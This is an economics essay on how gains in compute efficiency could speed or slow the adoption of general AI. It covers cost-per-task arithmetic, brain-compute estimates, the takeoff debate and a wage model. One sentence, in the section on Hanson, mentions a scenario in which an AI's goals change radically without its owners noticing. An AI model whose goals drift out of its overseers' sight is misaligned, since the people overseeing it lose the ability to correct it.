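# How efficiency gains could change the pace at which general AI is put to work

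## What it costs to have an AI system do an hour of human work

General AI systems are those able to do most of the cognitive work that people do for pay. Their effect on an economy depends on both their invention and their diffusion, meaning their spread into actual use across firms and occupations. Diffusion can be slow. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports from census data that 25 per cent of employed American adults used a computer at work in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, and that only 56 per cent did in 2003. The cost of an hour of work by general AI systems could speed up or hold back their diffusion. A large gain in efficiency, from better model designs or better chips, might put them to work quickly, might do so only gradually, or might change little because something other than price stands in the way.

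People disagree on whether general systems already exist. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI two to three years away in an interview covered by Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The arithmetic below applies to any system that can produce an acceptable result, so it does not depend on who is right.

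### From tokens to completed tasks

An AI model costs money to train and to run. Training is the long computation that fits the model to its data, and the developer pays for it before the model does any work. Running the trained model is called inference, and it costs money for every task. An employer comparing an AI system with a worker therefore looks mainly at the price of inference. Developers usually set that price per million tokens. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one. The tokens a model reads (input) normally cost less than those it writes (output).

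A falling price per token need not make work cheaper, because the number of tokens per task can rise at the same time. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for that reasoning, often without seeing it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measures the effect in Qwen-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Without reasoning, the model used an average of 1,943 tokens per question and answered 53.0 per cent correctly. With reasoning, it used 8,728 tokens and answered 77.1 per cent correctly. That works out to about 3,700 tokens per correct answer without reasoning and 11,300 with it, so the token price would have to fall by about two thirds for a correct answer to cost the same. This comparison slightly understates the value of reasoning, which presumably lets the model solve some questions it would otherwise miss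 however often it was asked.

At this point, what matters to a buyer is the cost per completed task, which is everything spent on AI to get one acceptable result, including long reasoning and failed attempts but not human checking. If each attempt costs *c* and a share *s* of attempts succeed, the cost per completed task is *c*/*s*. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured it on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition. At default settings, a correct answer cost about 2.5 cents from GPT-5.6 Terra, 7.7 cents from Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.6 cents from Claude Fable 5, the only one of the three to solve every problem. Costs also varied widely within a single model. Fable's median call cost 10 cents and its most expensive one $1.99, at the same price per token. Moon also cites an earlier finding that ranking models by listed token price gave the wrong order of actual cost in roughly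 a third of 336 comparisons.

Token use climbs much further when a model works as an agent, pursuing a task over many turns and calling tools such as a file search or a test run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 as agents on 500 real software problems and found that they used more than a thousand times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Most of the increase comes from rereading, because the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, sends the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns take 55,000 input tokens and a hundred turns take about 5 million, roughly ninety times as many. *The Harness Effect* (2026) derives this quadratic growth and notes that providers reduce its cost by charging about a tenth of the usual input price for text the model has already processed.

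It is less settled how the bill then divides between input and output tokens. Before that discount, *The Harness Effect* attributes nearly the whole cost to input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which applies the discounted list prices of the model Kimi K3 to coding runs, puts output at under 4 per cent of the tokens but at least half of the spending. Bai and colleagues found that input still dominated with the discount applied. The split evidently varies with the price schedule and the harness, so a cut in the price of output tokens could halve one firm's compute bill or barely change another's.

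Buyers also pay for an agent's unsuccessful runs. The models that Bai and colleagues studied generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, probably because they could not reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. Token use differed by up to thirty times between runs on the same problem, though a factor of two was more typical, and the more expensive runs were not noticeably more accurate. For all these reasons, the price of a token and the cost of a task can change at different rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the token price for a constant quality of model fell by about 40 per cent a year, but could not establish any fall in the cost per completed task. A rival estimate that Zhu cites puts the fall in task costs at about thirteenfold a year.

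### The adoption rule

The cost per unit of labour is the full cost of getting AI to produce what a person would produce in one hour, however long the machine takes. It includes the cost of human checking, which cost per completed task leaves out. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also uses human time to value AI output on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, multiplying the time an expert took without AI by the median hourly wage in the expert's occupation. The tasks come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which calls the plain ratio of human cost to model cost "naive" because reviewing the drafts and redoing the bad ones reduces the saving.

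Esposito and Zhang include the checking in a rule for when a firm gives a task to AI. For a task that takes a person one hour, the rule uses five quantities.

- *w* is the hourly wage, and therefore the cost of having a person do the task.
- *k* is the amount of compute that the task requires at the starting level of efficiency, retries included.
- *γ* (gamma) is efficiency, which starts at 1. Doubling it halves the compute that the task uses.
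- *p* is the price of one unit of compute.
- *v* is the time, in hours, that people spend on review and expected correction for each acceptable result.

With AI, the task uses *k*/*γ* units of compute, which cost *pk*/*γ*, and *v* hours of human time, which cost *wv*. The firm uses AI when the sum is no greater than the wage:

*pk*/*γ* + *wv* ≤ *w*

Subtracting *wv* from both sides gives *pk*/*γ* ≤ (1 − *v*)*w*. In words, the firm will pay for compute up to the value of the human time that it saves. Multiplying both sides by *γ*/*p* then isolates the compute requirement:

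*k* ≤ *k*\*, where *k*\* = *γ*(1 − *v*)*w*/*p*

The adoption threshold, *k*\*, is the amount of compute at which the full cost of having AI do a task equals the cost of a person doing it. Tasks that need less compute than *k*\* go to AI, and the rest stay with people. A higher wage or greater efficiency raises the threshold, and more expensive compute or longer review lowers it.

Suppose the wage is $60 an hour, review takes 0.2 hours, and the compute for the task costs $30. Review costs $12 and the full cost is $42, so the firm saves $18 by using AI. A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the compute cost to $3 and the full cost to $15. A second tenfold gain cuts the compute cost to 30 cents, but the full cost only falls to $12.30. The first gain saves the firm $27 on each hour of work, while the second, which may be just as hard to achieve, saves $2.70.

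This is because *γ* divides the compute term but not the review term. However efficient the system becomes, the cost cannot fall below *wv*, here $12, so the worker can cost at most 1/*v* times as much as the AI, here five times. If checking and correcting the result takes as long as doing the task (*v* = 1), the threshold is zero and the firm would not use AI even if compute were nearly free.

The second tenfold gain makes little difference to tasks that AI already performs, but it can make AI affordable for others that were far too expensive before. The table keeps the same wage and review time and adds two tasks that need much more compute.

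| Compute cost at the start | Full cost at the start | Full cost after a tenfold gain | Full cost after a second tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $42 | $15 | $12.30 |
| $400 | $412 | $52 | $16 |
| $4,000 | $4,012 | $412 | $52 |

If a worker costs $60 an hour, only the first task goes to AI at the start. The $400 task follows after one efficiency gain and the $4,000 task after two. With compute at $1 a unit, these gains raise the threshold *k*\* from 48 to 480 and then to 4,800.

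How much work moves to AI with each efficiency gain depends on how many tasks lie between the old threshold and the new one, which the rule alone does not determine. For their simulations, Esposito and Zhang assume that compute requirements are spread evenly between zero and two units and that AI begins with 20 per cent of tasks. At unchanged wages and compute prices, a 50 per cent gain in efficiency would then raise that share to 30 per cent, and a fivefold gain would raise it to 100 per cent. The even spread is a convenient assumption, which they do not present as an estimate. If real requirements differ by factors of a thousand, as those of a long engineering project and a short letter might, each tenfold gain would add only another portion of the tasks. Compute may also become more expensive as more firms want it, which in their model raises *p* and offsets part of the gain.

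The rule leaves out the one-off cost of fitting AI into a business. Esposito and Zhang say that where such an investment is needed, the discounted savings must also cover it. A task can therefore pass the test in the table and still not be worth automating for a firm that does it only twice a year.

The other is that the rule treats *v* as fixed. Their value of 0.2 is an assumption, but perhaps a plausible one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses grading time as a proxy for review time on GDPval's tasks and finds that review takes 109 of an expert's 404 minutes, or 27 per cent, which would limit the speed-up to about 3.7 times even if drafts appeared instantly. A more reliable system could lower *v*, since fewer of its results would need correction. Better work or quicker checking can therefore lower the floor, but cheaper compute helps only where it leads to one of them.

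A firm can also skip the checking, at the risk of paying for the errors later. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes a 182-page research paper that the model Claude Fable 5.2 produced with less than an hour of his time. He thinks it would have taken people months. No human has fully checked the results, so that time covers only a draft, and the cost per unit of labour is still unknown.

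### Where cheaper compute comes from

Efficiency can improve through architecture or hardware. An architectural gain is a change in a model's design, or in the software that runs it, that yields the same result with less computation. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. A hardware gain is more computation per dollar or per watt from better chips and systems. In the adoption rule, an architectural gain raises *γ* and a hardware gain lowers *p*. Because only the ratio *p*/*γ* enters the firm's decision, a tenfold gain from either source has the same effect on the threshold. A new design may run on existing chips, although it may require training a new model, whereas better chips have to be manufactured and installed in data centres before anyone benefits. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes past falls in token prices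 to both kinds of gain and also to price wars among providers, some of whom sold below cost. A price cut made in a price war lowers *p* without any gain in efficiency, and it may not last.

There are three competing views of what follows, which differ over which part of the rule will matter most. Some expect a breakthrough in architecture or hardware to cut *p*/*γ* so far that general systems would quickly become cheap for most cognitive work. Others expect a gradual spread, occupation by occupation, because tasks differ widely in the compute and review they need, so the falling cost per unit of labour will make automating them worthwhile at different times. A third group holds that price is not the main obstacle. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), for example, argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power keeps driving down the cost of automating a task while the cost of verifying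 the result stays tied to human time.

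## The case that an efficiency breakthrough would make general AI cheap quickly

People who expect the price of general AI to fall suddenly usually start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. General intelligence therefore cannot need a data centre. Present AI models may be an inefficient way to achieve it, and someone could discover a different algorithm that needs only a few chips. General systems could then do AI research themselves and find further savings. If all three premises hold, the price of compute relative to efficiency (*p*/*γ* in the adoption rule) could fall a thousandfold or more within a few years, leaving human review as almost the whole cost of most tasks.

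### What the brain comparison implies about cost

At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost about a third of a cent an hour. But anyone running AI also pays for chips, so the amount of computation the brain does matters more. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He used floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers.

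To estimate how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, Joe Carlsmith relies most on counting signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second (FLOP/s).

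Another method calculates a limit directly from the brain's 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and discusses the brain's communication bandwidth only briefly.

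He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. Both judgements assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

Carlsmith's range is wide enough to include both very cheap and very expensive labour. He uses the V100 for comparison, a data-centre chip that in 2020 cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The table spreads the purchase price of enough V100s over five years of uninterrupted work at full speed, ignoring the cost of electricity.

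| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Number of V100 chips | Purchase price | Chip cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a tenth of one | $1,000 | 2 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 | $100,000 | $2.30 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | $10 million | $230 |
| 10²¹ | 10 million | $100 billion | $2.3 million |

Newer chips lower the cost in every row, but the spread between the rows stays the same. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a general system would undercut nearly any office worker in a rich country. At 10¹⁷, which Carlsmith also finds plausible, it would have undercut very few people at 2020 prices. The brain comparison therefore supports cheap general AI only if the true figure is in the lower part of the range or chips have improved enough to make up the difference.

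Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that human-level AI needs relatively little computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is far more than most paid work requires. He assumes that the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second and that each takes one operation. He then divides by a large factor, perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for the chip, without simulating any neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is much faster than having the laptop simulate every transistor of a pocket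 calculator that does the multiplication. He admits that he does not justify the size of this factor. Even without it, his estimate is at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the card's rated speed.

Byrnes also points out that eight of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips already rented for less than $10 an hour in total, so general systems would be cheap even if his estimate were ten times too low. With the $60 wage and 0.2 hours of review from the earlier example, an error of that size would raise the full cost only from $13 to $22, though a thousandfold error would make a large difference.

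An error that large is possible. In a comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a reader objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, regular arithmetic that keeps the whole chip busy, while the brain's signals are sparse. The memory requirement is also uncertain. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a card with 16 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, but he kept his overall estimate.

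### A different route to generality

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which first learn by predicting vast amounts of human text. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that no amount of extra training will enable LLMs to found and run a large company without human help, but he expects a different kind of AI to do it. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure, and the instructions for building it have to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

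If he is right, almost every cost would fall at once. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough even to train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the OpenAI model that finished training in 2022. He thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects that step to take at most about two years.

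He also expects the one-off cost of fitting AI into each business to disappear. Eight billion people share basically the same brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can learn it without needing a specially developed brain. The general system he has in mind would learn the same way. This affects how quickly firms could use it, because cheap compute alone would not reduce the cost of integration.

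However, Byrnes's own forecast involves little diffusion. He expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone offers the new AI as a widespread service. Its developers would need little money for compute, so they would feel little pressure to earn revenue, and their engineers could focus on improving the system. There might never be a period when employers hand work to cheap general systems of roughly human ability. An economist can accept his cost estimate without accepting this forecast, which depends on the jump to superintelligence being so short.

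The algorithm might even need less computation than the brain. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of Deep Rybka 3.0, a chess program that was far stronger than Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations a second. A crude estimate for Kasparov's brain is 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than three million times as many. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and the brain did not evolve to play it, so savings on that scale may not carry over to work that draws on broad knowledge of the world.

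### When it would arrive, and what it would cost to train

The brain proves that an efficient algorithm for general intelligence exists, but we can't infer from it when people will discover one. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex and still disagree about what its layers do. Byrnes reads this as a sign that important ideas remain undiscovered, but it equally suggests that they are hard to find. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would take "probably 5–25 years", adding that nobody knows.

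Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but not that a breakthrough is coming soon. Yudkowsky, in a remark that Byrnes quotes, would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit general intelligence onto a home computer from 1995, but he does not know whether getting close to that would take more like a hundred years or a thousand. So someone can believe that intelligence needs very little hardware and still expect no fall in its price for generations.

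One reason to expect faster progress than in the past is that many more research groups can now afford experiments that use as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* estimates this at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The commenter still gives only about a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade if progress with LLMs stalls.

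The 20-watt figure also covers only running a brain that has already learned. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer then uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites the analyst Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year's work by the finished system. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the gap. Part of it may be that evolution did some of the brain's training in advance, in which case a developer starting from nothing would have to do that part too. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, expects training to need about 1,000 graphics chips because of memory, while Byrnes expects it to need one.

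Expensive training would not by itself make the finished system expensive to use. If training cost $1 billion and buyers ran ten million copies for 2,000 hours each, it would add 5 cents to the cost of each hour. The cost of training would matter more while researchers were still looking for a new algorithm. They have to train many versions that fail, and if each attempt costs millions of dollars, fewer people can try and the search takes longer.

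### Whether general systems would make themselves cheaper

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky treats this as a question of returns on investment, asking how much further improvement becomes possible when an AI uses its abilities to improve its own design or get more computing power.

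For efficiency, a simplified version shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that general systems find one doubling of efficiency, and that each doubling helps them find *r* more. If *r* is below one, the total number of doublings is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the systems find two doublings in all, which makes their work four times cheaper. With *r* at 0.9, they find ten, which makes it about a thousand times cheaper. If *r* is one or more, the gains continue until a physical limit or something else outside the formula stops them.

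The time between rounds of self-improvement also matters. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and output doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appear late. Without that delay, the same ratio would have doubled output every tenth of a second. Manufacturing better chips also causes delay, so rapid self-improvement would have to come mainly from architectural gains, at least at first.

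Nobody has measured *r* for general systems. Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people achieve vastly more. He acknowledges that brain size is weak evidence of exactly how high the returns are, and that some of the difference in achievement comes from language and large populations. He also thinks human research is very inefficient. Scientists spend years in school, communicate slowly and work only part of the day, whereas a trained AI researcher could be copied at will. He suspects that, after accounting for all such losses, a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilisation effectively applies to the relevant problems.

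Yudkowsky also describes a contrary scenario in which each further improvement takes exponentially more computation, so the returns soon dwindle. In an intermediate case, *r* is only slightly above one. The first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's cognitive work, and their share grows as they get cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who expects progress to come from the whole economy rather than from one AI improving itself.

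Byrnes thinks self-improvement matters less than Yudkowsky does. He thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters, and further gains would only shorten an already short period. The argument for a rapid fall in price depends almost entirely on AIs doing AI research, unless a new algorithm is cheap from the start, in which case they aren't needed.

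### Cheap from the start or expensive at first

If generality comes from a new algorithm that needs few chips, the first general systems will be cheap. If it comes from using more compute with present methods, they will be expensive at first, because each one will occupy a large amount of scarce hardware.

A new algorithm might still be expensive at first. Ryan, a commenter under *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that weaker and less efficient versions will come first. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another commenter supposes that the brain relies on something like 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful on its own, and an AI with only some of them might be general but extremely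 expensive to run.

Byrnes replies that an incomplete version would do nothing impressive that LLMs cannot already do, so it would attract little use or money. He also expects researchers to make the method efficient early, since nobody wants to wait a year for a training run. Ryan's sequence seems more likely to me only in that it matches what happened with LLMs, whose basic design fits in a short guide but took years of research to make useful.

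Byrnes's 2023 estimate also leaves room for an efficiency breakthrough. It describes the hardware that general AI would need about three years after the method becomes widely known. If the estimate is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force.

Some people who expect general AI to be expensive at first still expect rapid change, because the most valuable uses can justify a high price. GPT-4 cost 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens in 2023. If a developer achieved generality by spending 300 times as much on training, and the price of output rose by the same factor, 1,000 tokens would cost $18. A person speaking at 130 words a minute produces about 10,400 tokens an hour, so an hour of machine output at that rate would cost about $187. A 2,000-hour year would cost roughly $374,000, which is about what an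 elite professional earns.

The price of output would probably rise by less than that. Developers usually get the best results by splitting extra training compute about evenly between a larger model and more data, and only the larger model costs more to run. The same 300-fold increase would then bring the hourly cost to roughly $10 to $15.

Both figures assume that a model needs no more tokens than a person would speak while doing the same work. Long reasoning and repeated reading by agents could raise the figures many times over, while cheaper chips would lower them. If each hour of work needs 0.2 hours of human review, a system that costs $187 an hour pays for itself only where the worker costs at least $234 an hour, compared with about $19 for a system that costs $15. The higher price would confine general systems to a few highly paid occupations, except where speed is worth paying for.

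AI research is one such exception. A laboratory might pay more than a human salary for an AI engineer that works ten times as fast, particularly if its work makes the next system cheaper. The expensive period could then be short, but only if the first systems find large savings that do not require new chips.

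## The case for a gradual spread set by the cost per unit of labour

Even a system that costs $187 an hour would have some customers, and it would gain more as its price fell. People who expect a gradual spread think general systems will have been earning money for years by the time they are cheap enough to use for almost everything.

### Why weaker and more expensive versions should come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed at length. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already make the economy grow almost as fast. Developers want their systems to be useful, so if an easy change could make a system ten times more useful, one of them has probably made it already,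 and few such changes should be left. For the same reason, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

An earlier version of an AI system may be worse than a later one only because it costs more to run. Suppose an AI system will one day do an engineer's work for $2 of compute an hour. If the cost falls steadily as the technology improves, the same work will have cost $20 an hour at some earlier date and $200 before that. The early versions would pay for themselves only in highly paid occupations. Developers can therefore sell to law firms and hospitals long before they can sell to call centres, and the early sales help pay for the next improvement.

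Christiano proposed testing for this path by checking whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so on this path annual growth would rise from roughly 3 per cent to 19 per cent before reaching 100 per cent. If AI caused the four-year doubling, it would be adding about as much output as the whole world now produces. Buyers would be paying trillions of dollars a year for AI before much better systems arrived.

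He still gives the sudden version about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate.

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has forerunners but denies that they have to matter. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI methods but played far better than its predecessors. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling even a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees, by his reckoning, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

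Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for inventing things, so a small change could produce a large gain in ability that evolution had left unexploited. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should leave fewer such gains unexploited. Yudkowsky replies that this difference between the two cases does not establish that progress in AI will be smooth.

His objection applies more to weaker systems than to expensive ones. An aeroplane that almost flies is no use to an airline, and an AI that can almost run a company may be no use to the company's owners. But an AI that can do a job at ten times the eventual price is useful wherever the job is valuable enough. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest if general systems start out expensive and then get cheaper, and much weaker if one discovery makes them both general and cheap, as Byrnes expects.

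Yudkowsky also doubts that the early revenue would appear, even if the technology improved smoothly. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour adds little if designing one already takes only a day and approval takes far longer. Weaker systems might then become obsolete before they are approved for use.

### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson bases his case on the history of innovation. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he says innovation consists mostly of many small, fairly independent improvements. Big ones are rare and add little to the total, which is why the overall rate looks steady. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress is not "lumpy" in any field when measured by how often each paper is cited. However, citations measure attention, and a paper that cut the cost of AI tenfold would not necessarily be cited ten times as often as other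 papers in its field.

Cost falls smoothly when efficiency improves in many small steps. A hundred independent changes that each raise efficiency by 2.3 per cent multiply to a tenfold gain. A single change that doubled efficiency would equal about 30 of them, which is noticeable but only brings forward gains that were coming anyway. A hundredfold change would equal about 200 and would dominate everything else. The gradual view is consistent with many doublings but few hundredfold changes.

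AI's record so far gives Hanson some support. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most are researchers at Google DeepMind, which has made many such changes itself.

Hanson argues against a scenario in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI software architecture and uses it to outgrow everyone else (quoted in Muehlhauser, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, 2016). In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he gives much less than a 1 per cent chance to a version of this scenario in which the AI's goals also change radically without its owners noticing. He argues that very large jumps are rare, as are technologies that improve almost every ability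 and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long.

A sudden fall in the price of AI requires far less than a takeover by one project. Nobody has to keep the discovery secret, and publishing it would lower prices faster because every developer could use it. The AI's goals don't have to change either. So someone could accept Hanson's very low probability for a takeover and still think a price collapse fairly likely.

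Hanson also allows for large jumps. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that learned by playing against itself, as evidence of sudden progress, Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He makes an exception for meta-innovation, his term for improvement in how people find and spread new ideas, which he considers very lumpy. AI systems that do research would be an obvious candidate for this exception.

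Smooth progress can also be quick. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, which is hard to defend after recent progress. He may still be right that AI improves in small steps, but he seems to have badly underestimated how quickly they would come.

### How wages become tied to the cost of compute

Christiano and Hanson give reasons to expect a steady fall in cost but say little about how an economy would respond to it. Restrepo (2025) models that response in *We Won't be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

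He treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers once someone has found out how. For a given kind of work, let *L* be the number of people doing it, *Q* the compute assigned to it, and *α* (alpha) the compute needed to replace one person. The amount of work done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

If *α* is 50, 500 units of compute do the work of ten people. If *α* is infinite, no amount of compute can do the work. Restrepo defines general AI as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every kind of work. This definition is demanding because it includes physical work and even therapy. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit. His *α* corresponds to *k* in the adoption rule, except that his systems need no human guidance, so review time is zero.

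As under the adoption rule, the tasks that need the least compute go to AI first, and the others follow as compute gets cheaper. Wages fall for a while each time workers leave an automated task and crowd into the remaining ones, then recover as growing compute makes the remaining human work more valuable. The order of automation holds among tasks open to people with the same skills. Across occupations, high pay can make a task worth automating earlier even if it needs a lot of compute.

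**Why compute takes over the role of labour**

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as energy, logistics and scientific research, from supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and customer support. Output can keep growing only if the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing.

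Compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though the usual theory of trade suggests that people would keep the kinds they do relatively well. Suppose that people did all the logistics and AI did everything else. As compute grew, the economy could make more goods but deliver no more of them. Delivery would become so valuable that it was worth diverting compute to it, however much it needed. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck.

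From then on, more compute is enough to produce more output. Before general AI, extra computers were of limited use without people to work with them. Afterwards, in the simplest case where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is now the economy's total compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People and computers add to output separately, and a worker who would take 1,000 units of compute to replace adds the same output as 1,000 more units would.

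**Why wages follow the cost of compute.** That worker's wage must then be 1,000 × *A*. Firms would use compute instead if it were higher, and would hire more people and use the saved compute elsewhere if it were lower. Each person earns the most in the task where replacing them would take the most compute, so that task sets the wage. People in supplementary work that firms leave to them earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

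Wages don't fall to zero, because compute never becomes free. However much there is, another unit still produces *A* of output. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before general AI. If they earned less, some could leave and work together in the old way, and total output would rise, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. This argument can fail if people and AI also compete for another scarce resource, such as land.

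But labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. It is at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which is a half when there is as much compute as human work and 1 per cent when there is 99 times as much compute.

In the long run of this model, the formula implies that wages would stay the same if an architectural gain halved the compute needed for every kind of work. Each unit of compute would produce twice as much, but replacing a worker would take half as many units, so the two effects would cancel. Total output would still rise. If the gain applied only to a small occupation, wages there would fall by about half.

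Whether the change is gradual depends on what holds it back. If people learn how to automate a task before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, firms automate it only once compute gets cheaper, and wages move smoothly. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition, and it matches the gradual view. If compute is already plentiful, firms automate the task as soon as someone finds a method. Employment in the task drops at once, and if it was the last task open to a group of workers, their pay drops suddenly too. He calls this an algorithm-binding transition, and Byrnes's cheap new algorithm would be an extreme case. Restrepo thinks the real path could mix the two, so his model shows what a gradual spread requires but not how likely it is.

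### How steep the ramp could be

The model doesn't specify how many tasks become affordable each year. That depends on how fast costs fall and how much they vary from task to task. Nobody has measured this variation for all cognitive work, but a simple example shows how the two factors combine.

Suppose that firms can just afford AI for the cheapest task at the start, while the compute for the most expensive one costs a million times too much relative to the wage. With a $60 wage and 0.2 hours of review, the compute for an hour's work would range from $48 to $48 million. Suppose also that tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many lie between $48 and $480 as between $480 and $4,800. The whole range is six factors of ten. If costs fall by a factor *f* each year, the share of tasks that becomes affordable each year is

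log₁₀(*f*)/6

| Yearly fall in compute cost | Share of tasks opened each year | Years until all are affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5% | 20 |
| Threefold | 8% | 12.6 |
| Fourfold | 10% | 10 |
| Tenfold | 17% | 6 |

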